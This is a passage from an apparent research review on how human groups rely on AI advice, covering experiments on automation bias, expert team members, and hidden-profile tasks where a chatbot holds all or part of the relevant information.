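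Consumer research offers some independent support. *Algorithm Aversion in Joint Decision-Making* (Ulqinaku, Cakanlar and Sarial Abi, 2025) found across five studies that people were less averse to algorithmic recommenders when deciding with someone else than when deciding alone. The researchers attribute this to a stronger preference for neutrality in joint decisions. Algorithms were more popular when the two partners had different goals, perhaps because an algorithm favors neither partner. However, the studies tested whether people chose an algorithm or a human adviser, not whether they followed an algorithm when it was wrong.

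### Groups solving logic puzzles

In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026) obtained the opposite result with a different procedure. They gave master's students 19 logic puzzles, each with four possible answers, and advice from a simulated chatbot that explained its reasoning. The chatbot was right on 13 puzzles, including the first nine, which were meant to build trust. Twenty-two students worked alone and the others in groups of four.

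Every student first answered each puzzle privately and rated their confidence. Students working alone then saw the chatbot's answer and had two minutes to make a final choice. AI-first groups saw the chatbot's answer and then had two minutes to discuss it and agree on a final choice. Group-first groups spent one minute agreeing on an answer before seeing the chatbot's, then one minute reconsidering it.

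| | Private answers, combined | Group answer before advice | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-first groups | 58% | – | 79% |
| Group-first groups | 50% | 58% | 75% |
| Individuals | – | – | 69% |

Groups also showed less automation bias, which Natali and colleagues measured by how often people abandoned a correct initial answer for the chatbot's wrong one. Discussing the puzzles before seeing the advice reduced this error further, but made groups more likely to keep a wrong answer when the chatbot was right. Both individuals and groups reported more trust in AI after the experiment than before, so distrust is unlikely to explain the groups' resistance to wrong advice.

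The sample is too small to put much weight on these differences. The paper describes six groups, but its averages and statistical tests imply seven, three AI-first and four group-first. The chatbot was wrong on six puzzles, so the groups together had at most 42 opportunities to follow wrong advice, and only those where the group was initially right count towards the measure of automation bias. Final accuracy differed between the two orders by less than one puzzle per group, and none of the three final scores differed significantly from the chatbot's 68%.

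AI-first groups also had two minutes to consider the advice, while group-first groups had only one. This could explain why group-first groups were more likely to reject correct advice. Natali and colleagues mention this possibility, but also suggest that early discussion may have led to groupthink, in which members suppress their doubts to preserve agreement. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

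The measure of automation bias has a further problem in the AI-first groups. These groups gave no joint answer before seeing the advice, so their initial answer is a confidence-weighted combination of the members' private answers. Any change between the initial and final answers therefore includes the effect of discussion among the four members as well as that of the advice. Individuals had no such discussion, so the measure is not equivalent for individuals and groups.

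Results from the group-first groups do not support Natali and colleagues' conclusion that discussion with peers improved performance more than the AI did. These are the only groups in which the two effects can be separated. Combining the members' private answers gave 38 errors in 76 attempts. Errors fell to 32 after a minute of discussion and to 19 after another minute with the chatbot's advice. The larger improvement therefore came after the advice arrived, although the members were still talking during that minute, so the advice may not account for all of it.

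### Two-person flight crews

Psychologists studied this question in aviation long before modern AI. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared crews with people working alone on the simulated-flight task described earlier.

According to Skitka's report for NASA, 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons, and the co-pilot helped monitor the instruments while working through 75 multiplication problems. As in the earlier experiment, the automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six instructions that conflicted with the instruments.

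Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second crew member made no significant difference to either number. If someone working alone misses 1.85 of six events, two people monitoring independently should both miss only about 0.57. An improvement that large would have been easy to detect with 48 crews and 48 individuals. The second person evidently did not provide an independent check, perhaps because the co-pilot was busy with arithmetic, or because each member expected the other or the aid to notice problems.

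Participants varied so much that a difference of less than about 0.75 wrong instructions out of six would probably not have been significant. Adding a second person could therefore still help or harm slightly.

The researchers also tested three kinds of training and an on-screen reminder. Participants who learned about automation bias and how to avoid it followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Those told that they must verify every instruction followed an average of 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. Adding the word "Verify" to the aid's messages also had no significant effect. None of these measures reduced the number of missed events.

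In a parallel NASA simulator study, professional pilots flying in two-person crews made similar errors. The study shows that crews are susceptible to automation bias, but because no pilots flew alone, it does not show whether crews are more or less susceptible than individuals.

### Pairs that discount outside advice

Research on human advice suggests that groups would rely on AI less than individuals do. In *The Cost of Collaboration* (2012), Minson and Mueller asked people to make numerical estimates alone or in pairs, showed them estimates from other participants, and let them revise their own. The experiment had 252 participants, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Collaboration Can Breed Overconfidence*. Pairs gave significantly less weight to the outside estimates than individuals did, and their greater confidence in their own estimates accounted for the difference.

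Pairs can be right to give advice less weight than individuals do. If two people have combined their independent opinions, a third opinion of equal quality should receive a weight of one third, while someone working alone should give it one half. But this applies only if the pair's opinions are independent, and members who discuss a question before forming their own views may contribute little more than one independent opinion between them. Minson and Mueller found that pairs would have been significantly more accurate if they had given the advice as much weight as individuals did, so in this experiment the pairs' confidence made their estimates less accurate.

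The advice came from people, and the participants might have treated an AI differently. The experiment is still relevant because it shows how agreeing on an answer can make a group less receptive to later advice.

### Why the results differ

The four experiments differ in what participants had decided before they received the advice and in how groups reached their final answers.

| | Before the advice | Group's final answer | Groups compared with individuals |
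|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | No recorded judgment | Unanimous, yes or no | Followed more wrong advice |
| Natali and colleagues | Private answers, and in some groups a joint answer | Agreed, one of four options | Followed less wrong advice |
| Skitka, Mosier and Burdick | No recorded judgment | Pilot pressed the button | No significant difference |
| Minson and Mueller | Joint estimate | Agreed, a number | Gave less weight to advice |

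Groups resisted advice only in the two experiments where people had committed to an answer before seeing the advice. Minson anticipated this in 2011, before any of the experiments with modern AI. In an online discussion of her work with Mueller, she agreed with a commenter that giving pairs advice before they made a joint judgment would change the result, and she expected the advice to act as an anchor. Chiang and colleagues' groups saw the prediction at the outset, and many started their discussion from it. Overall, these groups were also not significantly more confident than individuals, so they lacked the extra confidence that led Minson and Mueller's pairs to discount advice.

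Natali and colleagues also asked individuals for private answers, so these can explain the difference only if they help groups more than individuals. This is plausible because a group of four can compare four independent answers, while an individual has only one. If each member has an even chance of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least one of them solves it is 94%. The tasks also differ in whether an answer can be proved. One member can prove the answer to a logic puzzle, but nobody can prove that a defendant will not reoffend. The type of task could explain as much of the difference as the private answers do.

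Committing to an answer doesn't always lead groups to reject advice, either. Gor and colleagues' trivia teams also agreed on a guess first, but readily gave it up when they had little confidence in it.

The requirement to agree is probably also part of the explanation. Chiang and colleagues' groups had to answer a yes-or-no question unanimously. With only two options, whenever members disagree, at least one of them already agrees with the AI. Natali and colleagues' groups also had to settle on one answer, but they had four options, so a divided group may contain nobody who chose the wrong answer the AI gave. Minson and Mueller's pairs had resolved their differences before the advice arrived, so it could not break a tie between them. In the flight crews, the pilot could act without the co-pilot's agreement.

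The AI's accuracy is a less convincing explanation. If groups relied more on more accurate systems, the extra reliance should have appeared with the chatbot, which was right on 68% of puzzles, rather than with COMPAS, which was right on 57% of cases. The chatbot also outperformed unaided participants by at least as much as COMPAS did.

Chance could explain Natali and colleagues' result much more easily than Chiang and colleagues'. In Chiang and colleagues' experiment, over-reliance differed by 15 percentage points between groups and individuals, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 25 points. The experiment was also preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data. Natali and colleagues studied only seven groups, so a few decisions in the other direction could have removed or reversed the difference they observed. The best current estimate is therefore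 that groups follow wrong advice more often than individuals when the groups see the advice first, must all agree and cannot prove who is right.

One experiment could test these explanations by giving individuals and three-person groups the same cases. Researchers would randomly assign some participants in both conditions to answer privately before seeing the AI's recommendation, and some groups to decide by majority vote instead of unanimously. If groups rely on the AI more than individuals do because it breaks ties, the difference should shrink under majority rule and come mainly from cases where members' private answers differed.

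## Placing experts in the team and telling the others who they are

Most groups in the previous section were students or crowdworkers with no special skill in the task. An organisation might hope to catch more of the AI's errors by including someone who knows the subject. To test this, researchers need some participants with more expertise than others, and must decide whether to tell the rest of the group who the experts are.

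### Creating expertise in a study

A researcher can recruit professionals, train some of the participants, give some of them a useful rule, or ask people to rate their own expertise. With each method, the experts may differ from their teammates in more than skill.

| Method | What else may differ | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit professionals | Age, motivation, work habits, confidence | Compare both groups' accuracy without the AI |
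| Train some participants | Time spent on the subject, confidence | Give the others equally long training on something unrelated |
| Give some a useful rule | Confidence, attention to whatever the rule covers | Measure confidence, and include AI errors that the rule does not reveal |
| Use self-ratings | Anything that makes people think well of their own judgment | Test everyone's skill as well |

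Professionals resemble the people who will use the system, but researchers cannot randomly assign ten years of accounting experience. They can randomly assign people to be trained or given a rule, but the resulting expertise is narrower. For example, a student who has learned one rule for spotting inflated CVs lacks an accountant's sense of which figures look odd.

Confidence is the hardest of these differences to separate from skill, and it matters because confident people are less likely to adopt an AI's answer. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) asked 611 people to predict how much water two fictional crops needed, given the sunshine, temperature and wind speed. For the first crop, participants learned that they could ignore temperature and should concentrate on wind speed. The second crop came with no hint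 and followed a more complicated formula. The average error was 8,000 to 9,000 gallons for the first crop and 12,000 to 14,000 for the second. Participants were also more confident about the first crop, with 40% at least fairly confident in their predictions, compared with 13% for the second. If people rely less on an AI after receiving a hint like this, the reason could be either greater skill or greater confidence.

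One way to separate confidence from skill is to give everyone the same lesson, then give half of them easy practice questions and the rest hard ones. People who had the easy questions should feel more confident without knowing more, and a short test without the AI would confirm that the groups are equally skilled. Any difference in their reliance on the AI would then come from confidence.

### Tutors and crowdworkers

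In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 crowdworkers. Participants read tutors' replies to a student who had solved a maths problem, and judged whether each reply was effective praise, which credits the student's effort instead of just saying "good job". GPT-4 labelled each reply as effective or not. In some conditions, participants also saw a written explanation, the relevant words highlighted, or both. Each person judged 20 replies per condition, four of which GPT-4 had labelled incorrectly.

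| | Over-reliance: tutors | Over-reliance: crowdworkers | Under-reliance: tutors | Under-reliance: crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (same errors made unaided) | 52% | 54% | 25% | 22% |
| Label only | 66% | 76% | 21% | 13% |
| Label and highlighting | 65% | 79% | 20% | 10% |
| Label and explanation | 75% | 80% | 16% | 12% |
| Label, highlighting and explanation | 72% | 84% | 16% | 8% |

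In three of the four AI conditions, tutors followed significantly fewer wrong labels than crowdworkers but also rejected significantly more correct ones. The exception was the condition that added only a written explanation. Because the AI was right 80% of the time, this resistance made tutors less accurate overall. Averaged over all conditions, they were right on 71.2% of replies, compared with 74.7% for crowdworkers.

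The tutors were barely better than crowdworkers at telling the AI's correct labels from its wrong ones. When they saw only a label, tutors followed 79% of the correct ones and 66% of the wrong ones, a gap of 13 percentage points, compared with 11 for crowdworkers. The tutors mostly gave the AI less weight than crowdworkers did, whether it was right or wrong.

Greater skill is an unlikely explanation, because without the AI the tutors were right on 69.6% of replies and the crowdworkers on 71.4%. All participants had just completed a lesson on effective praise, which may have removed any advantage the tutors had. The tutors were also much younger than the crowdworkers (22 on average, compared with 39). Chen and colleagues suggest that scepticism or confidence in their own expertise led tutors to override the AI, but they did not report a measure of either.

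### People who consider themselves experts

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) looked at confidence more directly in another experiment. It analysed the choices of 455 people who made eight personal-finance decisions, each with two good options and several poor ones. Participants chose an option, read the AI's advice and could then change their choice. The researchers classed the 115 people with the highest self-ratings of financial skill as experts.

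The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two conditions. In one, the AI advised on every decision. In the other, it gave no advice on two of the first six, and the instructions explained that it would advise only when its input was judged useful. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

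| | AI always advised | AI sometimes gave no advice |
|---|---|---|
| High self-rated expertise | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Lower self-rated expertise | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The AI always recommended a good option, so the self-rated experts who rejected its advice were not catching errors. Some of these rejections did no harm, however, because the AI recommended the other good option when a participant had already chosen a good one.

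Cases where a self-rated expert started with a poor option are more worrying. When the AI always gave advice, these experts accepted it 56.7% of the time early on and 41.4% later. When the AI sometimes gave no advice, acceptance rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. The later difference between the conditions was significant (p = 0.013), but the decline among those who always received advice could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and the whole analysis used only 182 responses.

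Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to the mental effort of repeatedly reconciling the AI's view with one's own. Self-rated experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes gave no advice (2.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6). But in the researchers' analysis, this reduction accounted for only about 2 percentage points of the 15-point rise in acceptance, so most of the effect has another cause.

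The effect of withholding advice depended on how people rated themselves, and the researchers found no evidence that it depended on how accurate their initial answers were. Accuracy over so few decisions is a noisy measure of skill, so skill may matter more than this result suggests. Still, a study that selects its experts by questionnaire may mainly measure the effect of confidence.

### Why experts reject correct advice

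A sensible policy can lead a team to reject some correct advice. The panel of accountants in the first section was right more often than its tool, so it did better by ignoring the tool than by always following it. The panel therefore rejected 5 of the tool's 80 correct recommendations, an under-reliance of about 6%, but this was a mistake in how it used the advice only if it could tell which 5 those were.

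Experts also reject advice that would improve their judgments. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research in which professional forecasters gave algorithms less weight than laypeople did and lost accuracy because of it. They also cite a study that found a similar pattern among radiologists. An expert who has already formed a diagnosis has to admit an error to accept a different one from the AI, whereas a novice may not have formed one. Experts may also have noticed failures that a novice would miss and concluded that the system is generally unreliable.

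### Overlapping and complementary expertise

Erlei and colleagues tested whether people make that kind of generalisation. One version of their AI made the best possible predictions for both crops. Another did so only for the crop with the hint, so its expertise overlapped with the participants'. A third did so only for the harder crop, so its expertise complemented theirs. Participants studied the AI's record on each crop and practised for ten rounds with feedback. They then made ten more predictions for each crop and decided each time whether to submit their own or delegate to the AI, without seeing its prediction.

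The AI's errors on one crop did not affect its accuracy on the other, and participants could see a separate record for each. Even so, when the AI made systematic errors on the harder crop, people delegated the easier one less often. They delegated it 35% of the time instead of 46% when random variation in the crops' needs was small and frequent, and 41% instead of 52% when it was large and rare. Most people would have done best to delegate the easier crop every time, because the AI's average error on it was about a third of the participants'. The AI's errors on the easier crop could instead lead people to delegate the harder one more often.

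If hiring panels react the same way, an accountant who sees the tool misjudge foreign qualifications may stop trusting its arithmetic. An experiment that tests a tool on only one kind of case would not detect this effect.

People can learn where an AI is strong under favourable conditions. In *Human-AI Teams and Complementary Expertise*, Zhang, Lee and Carter (2022) had people identify shapes with an AI whose skills ranged from the same as theirs to entirely different. Participants made a guess, saw the AI's guess, gave a final answer and immediately learned whether it was right. They relied on the AI more as its expertise became more complementary to theirs, and their performance improved. Their stated trust did not always change in the same way, which is another reason to measure reliance directly.

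A hiring panel may wait a year to learn whether it chose well, so it has much less chance to learn what its tool is good at. Researchers who want their results to apply to such panels should limit feedback in the same way, or at least compare groups with and without feedback.

### One expert among several people

An expert's knowledge changes a group's decision only if she notices the AI's error, mentions it and is believed. If she persuades nobody, she may achieve little. Suppose three people see only the AI's label, judge each reply independently and then vote. At the rates from the tutoring study, three crowdworkers would follow 85% of the wrong labels, and replacing one of them with a tutor would reduce this only to 81%. If the expert never followed a wrong label, the group would still follow 57% of them, because her two colleagues would outvote her whenever they both agreed with the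 AI.

Team members are more likely to listen to an expert if they know who the expert is. According to *Status cues and expertise assessment in groups*, a growing body of research suggests that groups perform better when members correctly identify their more expert colleagues and defer to them, but identifying them is not easy.

*Predictive models for human–AI nexus in group decision making* (Askarisichani, Bullo and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments in which four people answered quiz questions together, each with access to an AI agent. Every few questions, each member divided 100 chips among themselves and their teammates to show how much each person had influenced their answers. Members with more expertise had more influence, but so did those with more social confidence. Stronger performers were better at recognising the group's experts, while weaker ones, who had the most to gain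 from deferring to an expert, rated everyone more evenly.

Transactive memory is psychologists' term for a team's shared knowledge of which member knows what, and its use of that knowledge. In the hiring panel, it leads the chair to pass the tax paper to the accountant and a question about notice periods to the human-resources officer. A team with an AI also needs to know which cases the AI judges well and what information it does and doesn't receive. Without that knowledge, even a team that knows who its human experts are cannot tell when to prefer their judgment to the AI's.

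A researcher can measure transactive memory by privately asking members who would be most reliable on each type of question, with the AI as a possible answer. The researcher can then check whether the replies agree with one another and whether they match test results. For example, a panel might agree that its AI is the most reliable at assessing foreign qualifications, even though it scored worst on those questions.

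### Intensive-care teams with an adaptive ventilator

*Human-AI teaming* (Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues, 2023) studied how clinical teams draw on an AI's knowledge. It randomly assigned 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses at a Swiss hospital to 45 four-person teams. Each team diagnosed and treated a simulated patient in one of three life-threatening emergencies. The AI was a ventilator that continuously adapts to the patient's breathing, and every participant had worked with it for at least six months.

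The researchers used recordings to code 9,850 actions and remarks, such as looking up information on the ventilator, asking a colleague a question, proposing a diagnosis and voicing doubt. Two doctors scored each team's performance against a checklist, and the researchers split the teams into a higher-performing half and a lower-performing half.

The main analysis concerned what happened immediately after someone consulted the AI or a colleague. It used z-values, which compare how often one behaviour followed another with how often this would be expected by chance. A value above 1.96 means the sequence was unusually common, and one below −1.96 means it was unusually rare.

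| Sequence | Higher-performing teams | Lower-performing teams |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting the AI, then a new hypothesis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Consulting the AI, then voiced doubt | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Asking a colleague, then a new hypothesis | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Asking a colleague, then voiced doubt | −2.06 | −1.92 |

The higher-performing teams were more likely than the others to follow a consultation of the ventilator with a new idea or an objection, although they did not consult it significantly more often (about 16 times per 20 minutes, compared with 19). In one example, a clinician rejected a suggested diagnosis by pointing to the breathing patterns on the ventilator. Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to disagree when their information comes from a machine, because they are less exposed to personal blame.

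The study cannot show that consulting the AI made teams perform better, because the researchers did not control how teams used it. A team that already understood the patient's condition would know what to look for on the ventilator, suggest better diagnoses and score well. The two halves could also differ simply because their patients had different emergencies, since ventilator readings are probably more useful for diagnosing a collapsed lung than a heart attack.

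The z-values pool events from many teams, so a few talkative teams could have a large effect on them. The difference between 3.01 and 1.55 could be due to chance, but the one between 5.09 and 0.87 is less likely to be. A causal test would give every team the same emergency and randomly assign half of them an ordinary ventilator.

The doubts in this study were also about what colleagues said or did. The ventilator controlled the patient's breathing and displayed data, but it did not recommend a diagnosis. The results therefore suggest how an AI might help clinicians challenge one another, but do not show whether clinicians would challenge a wrong recommendation from the AI.

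### Naming the expert

When a group with an expert still makes a poor decision, its members may not have known who the expert was, or they may have known and not followed her advice. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations using teams made up entirely of language models. Researchers could adapt the design for teams of people.

In one task, four models ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. Each model gave its own ranking before the team discussed the items for four rounds. In the baseline condition, no model had special information. In the unnamed-expert condition, one model received the official experts' reasoning, but the others did not know which. In the named-expert condition, the researchers told the team which model was the expert and instructed it to adopt that model's ranking unless there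 was a clear reason to change an item. They also tested the expert alone and teams in which all four models had the expert information.

The table shows the average ranking error in this task and two others, so lower numbers are better.

| Task | Expert alone | Team of four experts | One unnamed expert | One named expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival on the Moon | 15.0 | 16.2 | 25.1 | 25.4 |
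| Survival at sea | 21.4 | 19.1 | 31.8 | 30.6 |
| Student election | 2.6 | 1.8 | 6.1 | 4.6 |

Teams of four experts did about as well as one expert alone, so discussion by itself did not cause the errors. The difference between the unnamed and named conditions measures how much teams lose by not knowing who the expert is, and the difference between the named expert's team and the expert alone measures how much they lose by not using what she knows. Naming the expert made almost no difference in the survival tasks but closed nearly half of the gap in the election task.

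In the Moon and election tasks, teams did worse when the other models proposed compromises between their own rankings and the expert's, and better when they adopted the expert's view. This pattern, found in the transcripts, may explain why the teams fell short of their expert. Larger teams fell further behind.

These results are a poor guide to how people would behave. Pappu and colleagues cite earlier research in which human groups matched their expert's performance once they knew who the expert was. *Is Your Team Using Its Biggest Resource?* (Baumann and Bonner, 2013) likewise reports that groups discuss information more thoroughly and weight it more appropriately when all members know who is expert at what. Pappu and colleagues suggest that the models may compromise because their training rewards agreeableness, but they did not test this. People have other reasons to give way or hold out,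 such as rank, embarrassment or wanting the discussion to end.

The experiment's method of creating expertise would also work differently with people. A model can use everything in its instructions, and each run starts afresh. A person who has had an hour's training forgets some of it, becomes more confident and may reveal her expertise by how she talks, so the others may soon identify the "unnamed" expert. Rankings also allow compromise, unlike a panel's decision about whether to hire someone.

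The largest change needed is to add an AI adviser. Pappu and colleagues measured whether a team deferred to its expert member, so there was no separate recommendation to accept or reject. A version for three-person human groups could use these conditions:

| Condition | Who has training in the subject | What the group learns |
|---|---|---|
| No expert | Nobody | Nothing about expertise |
| Unnamed expert | One member | Nothing about expertise |
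| Named expert | One member | That this member scored highest on a test |
| False expert | Nobody | That a randomly chosen member scored highest |

All groups would judge the same cases with the same AI recommendations, some of which would contain errors that only a trained person is likely to notice. Comparing the first two conditions would show what an expert contributes when the others don't know she is trained. Comparing the unnamed and named conditions would show what identifying her adds. The false-expert condition would show how much of that addition comes from the label alone, though it requires deceiving participants and explaining the deception afterwards. Testing some trained people individually would show how much of their expertise the groups use.

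Researchers have run similar comparisons in groups without an AI. Franz and Larson (2002), in *The Impact of Experts on Information Sharing During Group Discussion*, compared groups that had an identified expert, an unidentified expert or no expert. They also varied the type of task, because they expected it to affect how much information experts and other members contributed.

The announcement should identify the expert without giving her the final say, since that would also change role clarity. Pappu and colleagues' instructions did more than identify the expert, because they also told the others to start from its ranking. Test scores are a sensible basis for the announcement. *When Power and Expertise Collide, How Do Groups Decide?* (2024) found that accurate performance feedback helped people identify expertise, although groups did worse when they received such feedback and the worst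 performer was then given power over the decision.

Naming an expert can also make decisions worse if the researcher or employer chooses the wrong person. In the tutoring example, a vote among two crowdworkers and a tutor would be right on about 78% of replies. If the crowdworkers deferred to the tutor because of her job title, the group would be right on only 70%, the tutors' own accuracy with the AI's labels. Before naming anyone, it is worth testing whether that person makes better decisions with the AI than the group would by voting.

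## Dividing information between the team and the AI

Team members often differ in which facts they know, as well as in how much they know. On the hiring panel, the head of finance may have spoken to an applicant's former manager, while the accountant has marked the tax paper and the human-resources officer has read the references. An AI tool might have all of this information, part of it, or facts that nobody else has. Psychologists study how groups combine such information by using a task called a hidden profile, in which a group can identify the best option only by pooling facts that its members hold separately.

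### Building a hidden profile

Suppose the panel must choose between Applicants C and D, and every strength counts equally. The researcher tells all three members about D's three strengths but divides C's six strengths among them.

| Who has the facts | Strengths of Applicant C | Strengths of Applicant D |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | – | Interviewed well; has a relevant degree; has worked for a competitor |
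| Chair only | Sped up the monthly accounts; has managed five people | – |
| Accountant only | Made no errors in the tax paper; knows the firm's software | – |
| Human-resources officer only | Has excellent references; can start next week | – |

Each member knows two of C's strengths and three of D's, so each prefers D. All three would vote for D, although C has twice as many strengths in total. Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2007) use the same numbers in an example about a company takeover in *Group Decision-Making under Conditions of Distributed Knowledge*. They contrast it with a manifest profile, in which each member's own facts already point to the best option, so the group can choose well by voting without discussion.

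The AI's recommendation depends on which facts the researcher gives it. It should recommend C if it has all nine facts, but D if it has only the chair's five. The researcher can therefore produce a wrong recommendation without inventing any facts.

However, two applicants are too few to measure deference, because every member already prefers D, the applicant a wrong recommendation would favour. If everyone also knows three strengths of a third applicant, E, then D and E look equally good, and the AI can recommend whichever one the panel did not initially choose.

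The task needs checking before the experiment. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, a 2025 study of teams of language models, recommends writing hidden profiles with a table that shows which options are consistent with each fact, so that only the correct option is consistent with them all. With people, a researcher can give some volunteers all the facts and others a single member's sheet. If the volunteers with all the facts don't choose C, a group's failure to choose C is not evidence that it failed to pool its information.

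Hidden profiles also produce little data, because each team usually makes only one decision. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2025) used two equally difficult versions to compare a test with AI teammates fairly against one with human teammates. It also scored answers on a continuous scale instead of marking them right or wrong. Having teams make many decisions in one session is riskier. Brodbeck and colleagues describe an experiment in which groups made an average of 36 decisions in 56 minutes, and members exchanged opinions but paid little attention to anything else.

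Unaided groups usually fail at hidden profiles. Brodbeck and colleagues report that most studies found success rates between 0% and 30%. According to *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026), groups in 65 studies discussed much more shared than unshared information and were far less likely to find the best option than groups with complete information.

### Why groups miss the best option

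Brodbeck and colleagues' information asymmetries model attributes these failures to three habits. These habits do little harm when everyone's facts support the same choice, but they mislead a group facing a hidden profile. Each habit could raise or lower deference to an AI.

Groups often bargain over preferences instead of pooling facts. Members say whom they favour and stop discussing once they find a majority. An AI's recommendation then works like an extra vote. It can decide the outcome when members are split, as it did for some of the groups Chiang and colleagues studied, but three people who agree can outvote it even when it is right.

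Groups also talk mostly about facts that everyone has, partly because more people can bring them up. In a group of three where each member has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact known to only one member will come up 40% of the time, and a fact known to all three will come up 1 − 0.6³ = 78% of the time. As a result, the group will defer more to a wrong recommendation if the facts that would refute it never come up, and less to a correct one if the supporting facts are mentioned once and not discussed.

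People trust a fact more when someone else can confirm it, which Brodbeck and colleagues call social validation. Members can confirm the AI's facts if they have the same ones, which may make the group more willing to follow its advice, but they can't confirm a fact that only the AI has. Members also find facts more credible when they support an existing preference, so they may do little to scrutinize an AI that agrees with them.

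Disagreement weakens these habits. In one experiment that Brodbeck and colleagues cite, groups made better decisions when their members initially favoured different options, even if nobody favoured the best one. Staged objections from a devil's advocate were less effective. If an AI recommends an option nobody favours, members might re-examine their facts, or they might dismiss the recommendation as they would a staged objection.

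### A chatbot with all the facts or one person's share

In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a team's AI has complete or partial information. They asked 215 students in 81 teams to act as an airline's selection committee and choose a pilot from four candidates. Each candidate had ten attributes, such as "is stress resistant" or "is considered arrogant". Sixteen of the 40 attributes were shared across the three information sheets, and the other 24 each appeared on only one.

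| | Gamma | Each of the other three candidates |
|---|---|---|
| On any one sheet | 3 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 2 bad |
| On all three sheets combined | 7 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 6 bad |

Participants had ten minutes to memorise their sheets. Each team then met in person for up to 30 minutes and could earn a bonus for choosing Gamma. Teams worked under one of three conditions:

- **No AI:** three people, each with a different sheet.
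- **Fully informed AI:** three people with the same sheets, plus a chatbot with all 40 attributes that recommended Gamma.
- **Partly informed AI:** two people with a sheet each, plus a chatbot with the third sheet that recommended one of the other candidates.

The researchers told teams that the chatbot had relevant information, but not how much.

| | No AI | Fully informed AI | Partly informed AI |
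|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Gamma | 7 of 25 (28%) | 19 of 28 (68%) | 8 of 28 (29%) |
| Followed the AI's recommendation | – | 79% | 41% |
| Unshared facts mentioned | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Discussion intensity | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Questioning of the AI | – | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | – | 3.47 | 3.21 |

The fully informed chatbot more than doubled the share of teams that chose Gamma. Teams with the partly informed chatbot did no better than teams without AI, and both groups chose Gamma close to 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

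The acceptance rates correspond to 19 of 24 teams and 9 of 22, so they leave out some teams in each condition. On these figures, under-reliance was 21% with the fully informed chatbot and over-reliance was 41% with the partly informed one. Some of that 41% would have occurred anyway, because teams without AI chose a wrong candidate 72% of the time, an average of 24% for each of the three wrong candidates. The wrong advice may therefore have persuaded some teams, but with only 22 teams the difference between 41% and 24% could be due to chance.

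Rejecting wrong advice did not guarantee a correct choice, either. Thirteen of the 22 teams rejected it, but at most eight of them can have chosen Gamma, the correct candidate, so at least five chose another wrong candidate.

Zercher and colleagues measured discussion intensity by counting how often members mentioned and repeated facts, then adjusting for team size. Teams with the partly informed chatbot scored highest, but if the adjustment was to divide by the number of people, the two kinds of team with AI had the same total (0.52 × 3 = 0.78 × 2 = 1.56). The counts also include reading aloud, since the person at the laptop often read the chatbot's facts to the others.

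Questioning is a similarly adjusted count of the doubts participants expressed about the chatbot's answers, such as "I'm not sure if this is correct". The difference in questioning is too large for team size to explain. Participants rated their trust after the discussion, so lower trust may have been a result of the doubts as well as a cause. Some distrust was justified, since the partly informed chatbot's advice was always wrong.

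### Who found the best candidate

In a strict hidden profile, nobody starts out preferring the best option. Zercher and colleagues deliberately used a weaker version, and 23% of participants preferred the best option, Gamma, before the discussion. The paper's percentages and test statistics imply the following results for teams with and without a member who initially preferred Gamma.

| Before the discussion | Chose Gamma: no AI | Chose Gamma: partly informed AI |
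|---|---|---|
| At least one member preferred Gamma | 6 of 11 teams | 8 of 11 teams |
| Nobody preferred Gamma | 1 of 14 teams | 0 of 17 teams |

The partly informed chatbot led no team to discover Gamma, although it had facts in Gamma's favour. When a member already supported Gamma, most teams chose it despite the chatbot's wrong advice. With the fully informed chatbot, members' initial preferences made no significant difference.

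The fully informed chatbot's facts also seem to have mattered, so teams may have been persuaded by them rather than simply deferring to the chatbot. Of the 22 teams that obtained its complete list of attributes, 18 chose Gamma, compared with one of the six that did not. However, the teams chose what to ask, and some of the six may not have asked for a recommendation either.

The chatbot was also useful as a memory aid. In a recall test, participants could list only two or three of the six attributes they had read about each candidate. The fully informed chatbot could supply everything they had forgotten, so a printed list might have provided part of the same benefit.

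### Using the AI's facts but not its conclusion

An AI that has only some of the relevant information can get every fact right and still recommend the wrong option. The team then needs to use the AI's facts as evidence but reject its recommendation, because ignoring the AI altogether would lose that information.

In the pilot task, the same facts could support opposite conclusions. The chatbot's sheet listed three good and three bad attributes for Gamma, against four good and two bad for each rival, so its recommendation was reasonable on that sheet alone. But the facts that only the chatbot had, two strengths of Gamma and two weaknesses of each rival, strengthened the case for Gamma when added to what the two people knew.

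| Facts considered | Gamma | Each of the other three candidates |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's sheet | 3 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 2 bad |
| The two people's sheets combined | 5 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 4 bad |
| All three sheets combined | 7 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 6 bad |

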